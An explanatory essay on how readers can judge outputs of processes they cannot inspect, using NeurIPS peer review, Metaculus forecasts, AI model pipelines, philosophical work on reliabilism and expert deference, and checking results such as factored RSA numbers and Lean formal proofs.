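# Judging the outputs of reasoning that cannot be inspected

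## What the reader of a hidden process can and cannot see

An opaque process is one whose output a person can see but whose internal work they cannot inspect or follow. Journals decide on manuscripts this way, forecasting sites publish one probability in place of hundreds of individual guesses, and companies sell answers that a chain of AI models has researched, written and checked. People who cannot examine the reasoning have to judge the output by evidence from outside the process. Statisticians, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked out parts of how to do this. The *reader* is the person who must decide how far to rely on an output. A *judge* is any person, panel or model that gives a verdict on something.

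In December 2026, security officers at banks, hospitals and government suppliers were readers in this sense. On 2 December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a warning from three US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A day later, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced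 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the internet's cryptography. They also withheld the names of the algorithms, along with their methods and the exact timeline of the discovery.

A hospital's security officer has to use this to choose a date for converting the hospital's systems. Under the British timetable, which the agency left unchanged, organisations should convert their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own by the first half of 2027. Converting early takes money and staff time, converting late may expose patients' records, and the officer cannot read the mathematics that would settle the matter. The officer has only circumstantial evidence: who vouches for the finding, how many of them there are, and what they are doing at their own expense. Even their number is hard to determine,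 because Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and an outsider cannot tell whether British mathematicians reworked it or took it on trust.

The security officer in December had no code to run, but readers can test some other claims in the same field without trusting the reasoning behind them. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, discusses an attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours, so its finders can send the code to anyone, who can then watch it recover keys and sign messages of their choosing.

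### Peer review

Peer review looks more open than it is because it produces a lot of written argument. NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, is a convenient example because its organisers publish their procedure in detail. Its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

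The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) sets out the steps of peer review. Reviewers bid for papers, and the organisers use the bids in assigning them. Each reviewer writes a summary and a critique, scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6 and a score for their own confidence. An area chair, whose role is roughly that of a journal editor, reads the reviews and the paper and writes a meta-review naming the points most important to the decision. The authors then reply. The 2026 guidelines for a related track on the same timetable (NeurIPS, 2026) allow five days for this, followed by a week of discussion among authors, reviewers and chair, and another week for reviewers and chair alone. The chair then revises the meta-review, recommends a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair, who refers difficult cases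 up to the program chairs.

The decision depends on a judgement that the area chair makes mostly in their own head, not on a formula applied to the scores. The handbook advises area chairs to read the comments rather than focus too much on the scores, and it allows them to overrule unanimous reviewers if they justify doing so as thoroughly as a full review would. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement in combining reviews "largely determines our program".

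For accepted papers, NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-review and the discussion with the authors, without naming reviewers or chairs. It publishes these for rejected papers only if the authors opt in. Its list of what it makes public does not include the closed discussion or the conversations among chairs. The published reasons may also support a different decision from the one that was made. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* (2025), an area chair recounts recommending papers that the program chairs then rejected. According to a note under the meta-reviews, the program chairs made the final decision after consulting the senior area chairs, who had ranked the papers, and left the original meta-review in place. The authors therefore received a rejection with a meta-review that argued for acceptance.

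### Pooled forecasts

Forecasts are nearly the opposite case, since the rule for reaching the verdict is public but the reasons are often missing. Metaculus, a forecasting website, specifies each question closely enough that everyone knows beforehand what will count as a yes. Anyone who signs up can enter a probability. The site publishes the median of these forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, as its community prediction. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* encourages forecasters to explain themselves in the comments, but the site also counts forecasts submitted without an explanation.

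The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, passes half of the whole. Suppose five people give forecasts of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. With equal weights, the median is 20 per cent. If the two highest forecasts are the newest and count three times as much as the others, the weights are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, which add up to 9. The running total passes 4.5 at the fourth forecast, so the site publishes 40 per cent, the same figure it would publish if all five people had said 40.

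The pooled probability therefore depends partly on the rule used to combine the forecasts. In an older post, Metaculus described a second figure, calculated by giving more weight to forecasters with better past performance and then extremising the result, which means moving the pooled probability further from 50 per cent. Neither rule can recover what each forecaster knew, because forty people who read the same newspaper article can produce the same numbers as forty who made separate inquiries.

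### A chain of models

A pipeline is a sequence of steps, usually run by AI models, in which each step works on the output of earlier ones. Suppose a hospital's security officer asks a pipeline whether the hospital's infusion pumps can run the new encryption. One model turns the request into search queries, collects sixty web pages and keeps twelve. A second drafts an answer from those twelve. A third compares the draft with the pages and flags unsupported statements, and a last model condenses the corrected draft into one paragraph with a few references.

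The officer sees only the paragraph, not the forty-eight discarded pages, any objection that the checker raised and the drafter ignored, or any "probably" lost in condensing. If the manufacturer's correction notice was among the discarded pages, the checker could not have caught the error, because it compared the draft only with the twelve remaining pages.

The company that runs the pipeline may keep a log of all this and may even share it, but a complete log still would not show why the first model dropped a given page. Each of these models is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. The log contains the text that went into and came out of each step, but not the reason a model produced that output. Some models also write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. How accurately this text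 describes what produced the answer is a separate question.

### Why the work is out of sight

These examples involve three different obstacles. One is that somebody withholds the work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their methods and NeurIPS does with its closed discussions. Disclosure would remove this obstacle, but there can be good reasons not to disclose. For example, publishing a method for breaking encryption would also show others how to break it.

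Sometimes the work is too long or too complex to follow, even though every part of it can be inspected. An ordinary computer carries out a billion elementary steps in about a second. A person checking one step per second without sleep would need almost 32 years to finish.

Sometimes the work has no form that a person could follow. The numbers inside an LLM are the usual example, but a forecaster who settles on 15 per cent by feel, and can say no more about it, is similar. In a comment on Schliesser's blog essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), Kenny Easwaran wrote that much of the opacity in relying on LLMs is the same kind we face in relying on human experts.

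Philosophers describe obstacles of length and form as *epistemic opacity*, a term from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes his 2009 definition: a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Read literally, the first definition also covers withheld work, since a person without the file does not know what is in it. The term is more useful where handing over the file would not help.

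Durán and Formanek take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, and they distinguish two ways in which X may not know them. X may lack access to the steps, for instance because the machine generates and discards them too fast. Or X may have every step but be unable to survey them. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and X can check it in finite time. How many steps are too many depends on who is checking. Someone who knows a computer's circuits well can account for every step of a tiny program that prints a greeting, so that program is not opaque to that person. Durán and Formanek judge essential opacity by what humans can do with limited time, space and mental capacity, rather than by what is merely logically possible. By that standard, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, including many whose individual steps are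 all trivial.

The definition is relative to a person, and this matters in practice. One commenter on Schliesser's essay objected that he could not explain his refrigerator or his phone either, and nobody calls for an inquiry into those. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent and so depends on circumstances. Another commenter proposed asking whether the relevant experts can work out the cause when the thing fails, as they usually can with a refrigerator. A third, D. S. Battistoli, used much the same test to separate LLMs from government offices. A ruler can send an auditor to ask officials why they reached a decision, even if their memories and honesty are imperfect, but no auditor can yet map how an LLM produced its output. Schliesser largely agreed but did not want to rule out better auditing of models in future. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what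 can be recovered afterwards, since at the moment of decision a hospital officer can see about as little of a ministry's reasoning as of a model's.

### Being right and being consistent

*Reliability* is how often a process is right on a stated class of questions. The class has to be part of the claim because a model that answers 95 in 100 questions correctly on French grammar may get only 40 in 100 right on tax law. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, also counts an algorithm as reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, but treats this as a propensity, not merely a track record. The difference matters when the record is short or the next question is unlike the earlier ones.

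*Repeatability* is how often a process gives the same verdict when someone reruns it on the same case, whether or not the verdict is right. A bathroom scale that shows 72 kilograms every time a 70-kilogram person steps on it is perfectly repeatable but wrong.

Measuring reliability requires *ground truth*, which is the right answer, established independently of the process being judged. Forecasts are easy to check because the event either happens or doesn't, though the reader may wait years to find out. The reader can compare some statements in the pipeline's answer with the manufacturer's manual. The December discoveries also have a ground truth, but only people with access to the restricted findings can establish it. Peer review is harder to check. Later readers may find a fatal error in a paper, but whether a sound paper was important enough to accept is largely a matter of further opinion.

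The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the claim is true, before any verdict is known. It is easy to confuse with the share of cases that a judge passes. NeurIPS accepted 24.5 per cent of its submissions in 2025, but the share that deserved acceptance could be higher or lower.

### Evidence from outside

Philosophers dispute whether outside evidence can justify belief in a result whose working nobody has followed; Durán's computational reliabilism is one argument that it can. The evidence itself comes in several forms:

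- a check on the result, such as running an attack's code or opening a cited page;
- error rates from a labelled sample, meaning a set of cases with known ground truth;
- a track record of earlier forecasts, scored against what happened;
- repeated runs on the same case, as when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers;
- tests that need no right answers, for example whether a verdict changes when only the wording of the question does;
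- agreement among several judges, discounted for the information and habits they share;
- the individual forecasts behind a pooled number, and the rule that combined them;
- the explanation that comes with the result;
- in a pipeline, the records of the separate steps and any checks between them.

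## Whether it is reasonable to rely on what you cannot follow

People believe the figure on a pocket calculator although few could say how the device divides. One account of why this is reasonable is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer need not understand the process, or even know that it is reliable. Goldman illustrates the value of a reliable process with an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck.

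### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Formanek adapted this theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A researcher may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody could check all of its steps. Unlike Goldman, they also expect the researcher to have reasons for calling it reliable, because one faulty part can make the whole simulation unreliable. For instance, a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated begins by scattering households at random. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the model's results. The researcher therefore needs evidence that the program works, and then evidence that the test of the program was sound. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends.

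Durán and Formanek look in four places for reasons to rely on a computer simulation that people cannot follow. The first is verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real thing. The second is robustness analysis, which means building several different models and seeing whether they agree. The other two are the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the knowledge of experts. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but the order can change with the field. Climate scientists have few data to validate some simulations against, so expert knowledge counts for more there.

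Their example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, which Marco Ajelli and colleagues published in 2010. One simulation followed individual people through a realistic network of contacts, and the other moved groups of people between geographical cells. The two epidemics peaked at almost the same time, but the epidemic in the cell-based simulation infected a share of the population 5 to 10 per cent larger, because that simulation assumed that people within a cell mix evenly. The agreement is thus better evidence about the epidemic's timing than about its size. Both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not reveal an error in those conditions.

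Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and contrasted it with transparency, which justifies an output by showing which variables and functions inside the program produced it. His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 1,120 showing people without convictions and the rest showing people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it picks out the convicted or wanted person about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

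Durán argues that looking inside this network would not justify calling a stranger a criminal. An inspection might show that the network relied on the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, but it could not show that either has anything to do with crime, which depends on laws and social circumstances. Transparency is therefore not enough. Durán thinks it is not always necessary either, because outside evidence can establish that an algorithm is reliable. He looks for this evidence in the algorithm's technical performance, its fit with established science, and its reception by scientists and others after testing and debate.

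Inspection is somewhat more useful than this suggests. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation of the network's outputs could show that it ignores everything scientists consider relevant to crime. That would be a good reason to reject the outputs. The example is also awkward for reliabilism, because anyone who only counted correct answers would have to call the network reliable on those photographs. Durán avoids this conclusion by also requiring a fit with science. One could also question whether those photographs were the right cases to count.

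### Which cases to count

A reliability figure applies to a class of cases, but any single output belongs to many classes. This is the reference-class objection to reliabilism, also called the generality problem. Suppose a diagnostic program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients: 860 of the 900 with common conditions and 40 of the 100 with rare ones. A patient with a rare condition belongs both to the class of all patients, where the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and to the class of patients with rare conditions, where it is right 40 per cent of the time. Narrowing the class further does not help, because the narrowest class contains only this patient, and the program's reliability there is either 100 or 0 per cent. A reliabilist has to choose one of these figures, but the figures themselves do not determine which.

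Durán accepts part of this, since he allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for diagnosing cancer and recommending treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. A Danish hospital would have been unwise to rely on the American results, even though local doctors can be wrong too and some of the gap may come from differences in medical practice.

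A reader can use the narrowest class of cases that is still large enough to measure, and divide cases only by features that plausibly affect whether the process succeeds, such as a patient's condition but probably not the day of the week. Two careful readers may still divide the cases differently and get different reliability figures for the same output. So a reliability figure can support a belief only together with an argument that the present case resembles the cases used to calculate it.

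### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think that it ascribes reliability to the wrong thing. They argue that a person's belief needs justifying, and that people form beliefs by interpreting what a machine displays. Their example comes from KIARA, a project to build a robot that can explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as beyond doubt, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who does not know this could take a clear map to mean that a room is safe when the contamination is in a liquid or in the air. Two people can therefore see the same output and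 differ in how often they form true beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán has since acknowledged that the process includes the setting in which people use the algorithm, though he has not worked out what follows.

They also argue that no single success rate is high enough for every use. In their example, a driver sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and plans to return on Saturday, remembering that the bank opens then. If a late deposit means a small fine, the memory seems good enough. If a late deposit would be disastrous, the driver ought to check the opening hours, although the evidence is the same in both cases.

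One way to decide how reliable an output must be is to compare the harm from each kind of error. Suppose that sending an officer into a contaminated room is 99 times as bad as needlessly delaying the search of a safe one. Entering is then worthwhile only if the chance that the map is wrong is below 1 in 100, where the expected harms are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). Some philosophers object that the stakes affect what it is sensible to do but not whether a belief is justified. This dispute matters little to the officer, since both sides would want more evidence when a mistake could kill someone.

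Most users cannot work out such error rates themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to do it for them, testing the machine together with the training of the people who use it. Certifiers would need a "construction model", Schmidt and Blatt's term for a document that lists the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers expect. So some transparency is necessary for the certifier, though not for every user, and users still have to decide which certifier to believe.

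### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the founder of process reliabilism asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, because the layperson lacks the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five sources of evidence:

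- the arguments that each expert gives, including their criticisms of the other's view;
- agreement from additional experts;
- assessments of the two by other experts, including degrees and accreditations;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

A novice usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument, but when two experts disagree, the novice may notice that one rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman treats this as a real but fallible sign of expertise, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are. He is also wary of judging a view by how many people hold it, because if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

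Goldman gives particular weight to track records because a novice can sometimes assess them without any expertise. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside that field and the novice may be able to find out, perhaps only later. Few people can check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Someone who has seen one astronomer's predictions come true and another's fail has some evidence of how reliable each is, even if they know no astronomy.

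Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that applying these criteria takes expertise in the disputes where novices most need them. In the climate debate, sceptics include skilled debaters and scientists with excellent credentials. They attribute the scientific consensus to groupthink, and when accused of financial bias, they reply that climate scientists need grants. To judge the charge of groupthink, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another. All scientists rely on one another to some extent, and the right amount varies by field.

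Levy thinks that track records have the same defect. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Track records are even harder to judge in public policy. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but other evidence suggests that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts cannot agree on what happened, a novice can hardly tell whose predictions were right. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such a dispute to an expert who makes judgments in someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

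Levy argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they employ, and someone who trusts a sceptical institute will trust its prize-winners. The criteria therefore help only people whose trust was already well placed. Levy would prefer institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as trade associations and stock exchanges once helped buyers who no longer knew their sellers.

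Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public controversies because, as he notes, a track record that is easy to read tends to end the dispute. Many opaque processes are easier to examine than the parties to such a controversy. For example, a hospital can test a diagnostic program on 500 old cases whose outcomes it knows, but a citizen cannot test two rival climate scientists this way. The hospital still has to trust the pathologists who established those outcomes, so Levy is right that some trust is always needed. But the hospital probably has much better grounds for trusting its pathologists than for trusting the program's seller.

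### What deferring means

A reader who has found a trustworthy expert must still decide how to use the expert's probabilities. Philosophers usually answer with a principle called Reflection, under which the reader adopts those probabilities on learning them. Formally, Reflection requires that π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q) for every claim q. Here π stands for the reader's probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set that the expert might have. The vertical bar means "supposing that".

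Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection fails when experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain of being the expert. One of their examples has only two possibilities, a and b, which the reader considers equally likely. It can be told with two advisers. If a is true, the expert is Ann, who gives a probability of 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b. If b is true, the expert is Ben, who gives 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. Supposing that Ann is the expert, a must be true, so the reader's probability for a should be 1, but Reflection would require 0.9. The two numbers differ because Ann allows a 10 per cent chance that Ben is the expert, while the reader is supposing that he is not.

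One repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Ann would then also move to 1, which removes the conflict. Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too permissive. If the expert instead assigned only 0.2 to a when a is true, and only 0.2 to b when b is true, they would favour the wrong answer every time. They would still pass the repaired test, because anyone who learned which adviser was the expert would also learn the truth.

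They instead propose a principle called Total Trust. If the reader learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, the reader's own estimate should be at least t too. In symbols, E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t for every quantity X and every threshold t, where E is the reader's estimate. The probability of a claim counts as an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

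Ann and Ben pass this test. If the reader learns that the expert's probability for a is at least 0.6, they can infer that Ann is the expert and a is true, so their own probability for a rises to 1, which is above 0.6. If they learn only that the expert's probability is at least 0.2, they learn nothing new, since that is true either way, and their own probability stays at 0.5, which is above 0.2. The expert who always favours the wrong answer fails the test. If that expert's probability for a is at least 0.8, then a is false and the reader's probability for a should be 0.

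Dorst and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of possibilities, Total Trust is equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities to one's own for every decision. Suppose the reader is offered a bet that pays £5 if b is true and costs £1 if a is true. Deciding alone, the reader would accept and expect to gain £2. If the reader leaves the decision to the expert and the expert is Ann, she would decline, because by her probabilities the bet loses 40p on average. If the expert is Ben, he would accept. The reader then has an even chance of winning £5 and no chance of losing £1, so expects to gain £2.50. The reader would not expect to do worse on any bet by leaving the choice to the expert.

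Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. The table shows this for the probability of a, with error measured as the squared difference between the probability and the truth.

| | Expert's probability of a | Reader's probability of a | Expert's squared error | Reader's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a is true | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
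| If b is true | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The equivalence holds only if the reader expects the expert to do at least as well on every proper measure of error, meaning every measure on which people expect to score best by reporting what they really think. One measure is not enough, because a forecaster who scores better on it can still be the wrong person to make a particular decision. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample that can be restated as a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to say 90 per cent or 40 per cent. The event happens in 80 per cent of the cases rated 90 and in none of those rated 40. A reader who knows only this gives the event a probability of 40 per cent and expects a squared error of 0.24, while the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.165. But if a ticket costs 85p and pays £1 if the event happens, a reader who follows the forecaster will buy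 it whenever the forecast is 90 per cent and lose an average of 5p per ticket.

Trust can also be limited to a subject. A person may want to use a weather forecaster's probabilities for every decision that depends on rain, but not for decisions about food.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

A reader who would leave every decision to the expert should not always adopt the expert's probability. If Ann is the expert but is only 90% sure of it, a reader who learns that she is the expert should be certain of it. Philosophers who write about authority disagree on the related question of whether people who learn an expert's view should set aside their own reasons or combine them with that view.

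Linda Zagzebski defends setting aside one's own reasons in favor of an expert's judgment, a position called preemption. Her argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a novice answers 70. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the expert must be right in 20 more of the disagreements than the novice. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 34 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of them. A novice who always follows the expert scores 90, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements scores about 80.

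Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, which treats an expert's word as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She suggests that a novice could do better than the expert by deferring except when certain that the expert is wrong. This works only if the novice is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the expert. Defenders of preemption can answer that a novice who manages this is the better judge in those cases, so the expert had no authority on those questions. This answer is consistent, but it makes preemption hard to apply because people rarely know in advance which questions those are.

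The case for adding is clearer when the novice has information that the expert lacks. A patient may remember an allergic reaction that is missing from the medical file. The doctor knows far more about drugs, but a patient who ignores this memory discards information the doctor would want. The philosopher Adam Elga proposes that in such cases the novice should adopt the probability the expert would assign if the expert also had the novice's evidence. The patient can tell the doctor about the reaction, but when a process accepts no further information, the reader has to estimate what difference that information would have made.

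Doubt about the expert is also a reason to add the expert's judgement to one's own rather than defer entirely. Suppose a reader gives a claim 40 per cent, an expert gives it 90 per cent, and the reader is 80 per cent sure that the expert is the better judge. If the reader would adopt the expert's figure when the expert is the better judge and keep their own otherwise, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent. This assumes that hearing the figure does not change the reader's opinion of the expert. Under this rule, the reader would move to 90 per cent only if certain that the expert is the better judge.

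The total evidence view therefore seems right in principle, though Raz's arithmetic is a good reason to apply it carefully. Overruling a better judge on a vague feeling will usually reduce accuracy, but doing so because of a specific fact the judge lacked may improve it. If the hospital's pipeline discarded the manufacturer's correction notice and the security officer has a copy, the officer should use it.

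## Checking the result instead of the process

A reader who can check an answer does not have to rely on anyone else's judgment of it. For some questions, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. How the answer was found then hardly matters, because a correct guess passes the check as easily as a correct answer reached by a careful method.

### One multiplication

Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to give a large number. RSA-896, a 270-digit number, is a public factoring challenge. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude, and prints the number with its two 135-digit factors. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so a single graphics processor would have needed about 30 years.

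A laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second. Someone with pencil and paper would need 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, or about five hours at one per second, plus time for the addition. A weaker check takes a minute. The last three digits of a product depend only on the last three digits of its factors, here 919 and 489. Their product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

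Finding the factors takes far more computation than checking them because the finder has to search for the pair of primes that the checker is given. There are more than 10¹³² primes with 135 digits. Factoring programs use much better methods than trying them one by one, but they still have to search.

Multiplying the factors shows that they are correct, but not that Claude did the work or how much harder the next number would be to factor. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that ordinary computers still could not factor RSA-2048, whose size is common in practice. Readers have to assess that judgement in some other way.

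Many quick checks can show that a solution is valid but not that it is the best possible. Duede and Davey describe an example in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. It concerns strings of eight digits, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of such strings in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues had an LLM write programs to build cap sets, and one program produced a set of 512 strings, when the previous record was 496. For any two strings, exactly one third string would complete a forbidden trio, so a checker only has to confirm that this string is missing from the set for each of the 130,816 pairs. This establishes that a cap set of 512 strings exists, but showing that 512 is the maximum would require a proof.

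### What a proof checker certifies

Proofs in ordinary prose take a lot of work to check. First Proof is a project that tests AI on research mathematics, and its organisers found some of the first solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. After the second round, Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was how hard the solutions were to check.

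A formal proof is much easier to check because its author writes it in an artificial language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean is currently the best-known system for this. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including code written by LLMs, as "untrusted search". A model may try a million dead ends before it finds a proof, and the kernel checks the proof just as it would a mathematician's.

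The check is usually quick, but not always. One kernel checks Mathlib, a mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who uses Lean, describes running out of memory while trying to check it. Anthropic had to lend the mathematician a machine with 96 processor cores.

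A tool named comparator makes the guarantee precise. A person writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the model supplies a proof in another. If the tool accepts the proof, then according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index:

- the proof establishes the same statement as the one in the person's file;
- it uses no axioms beyond those on a list that the person has permitted;
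- the Lean kernel accepts it.

An axiom is a statement that a proof may assume. Without the limit on axioms, a model could add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the invalid disproof. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one kind of expression. He adds that the disproof also passed nanoda, a second kernel written independently by another programmer,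 because the copy used was a week old and contained an unrelated bug that also let the disproof through. Lean's developers had a fix for Lean's kernel ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later de Moura reported several. An OpenAI security model had found more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent, so some trust is still necessary. But a false proof would now have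 to get past several different programs, which seems unlikely if the reader runs current versions of all of them.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but people have to judge whether the statement means what its authors claim. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

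This slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone wrote the condition as "n is at least 3 and at most 2", no exponent would qualify, so the theorem would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

An expert can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully, and it treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors.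 If the list omitted a group, the claim that it was complete would be false and could not be proved. But if the definition of a simple group were too narrow, the proof would still go through, and the theorem would be weaker than advertised.

Sometimes the formally proved theorem is openly different from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. The small website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* found the same problem when it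 audited its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

The prose proof that accompanies a formal one may also be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. A model can change the argument when it has to produce a proof that Lean will accept. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the formal theorem, but it matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse its steps, because Lean's kernel has not checked those steps.

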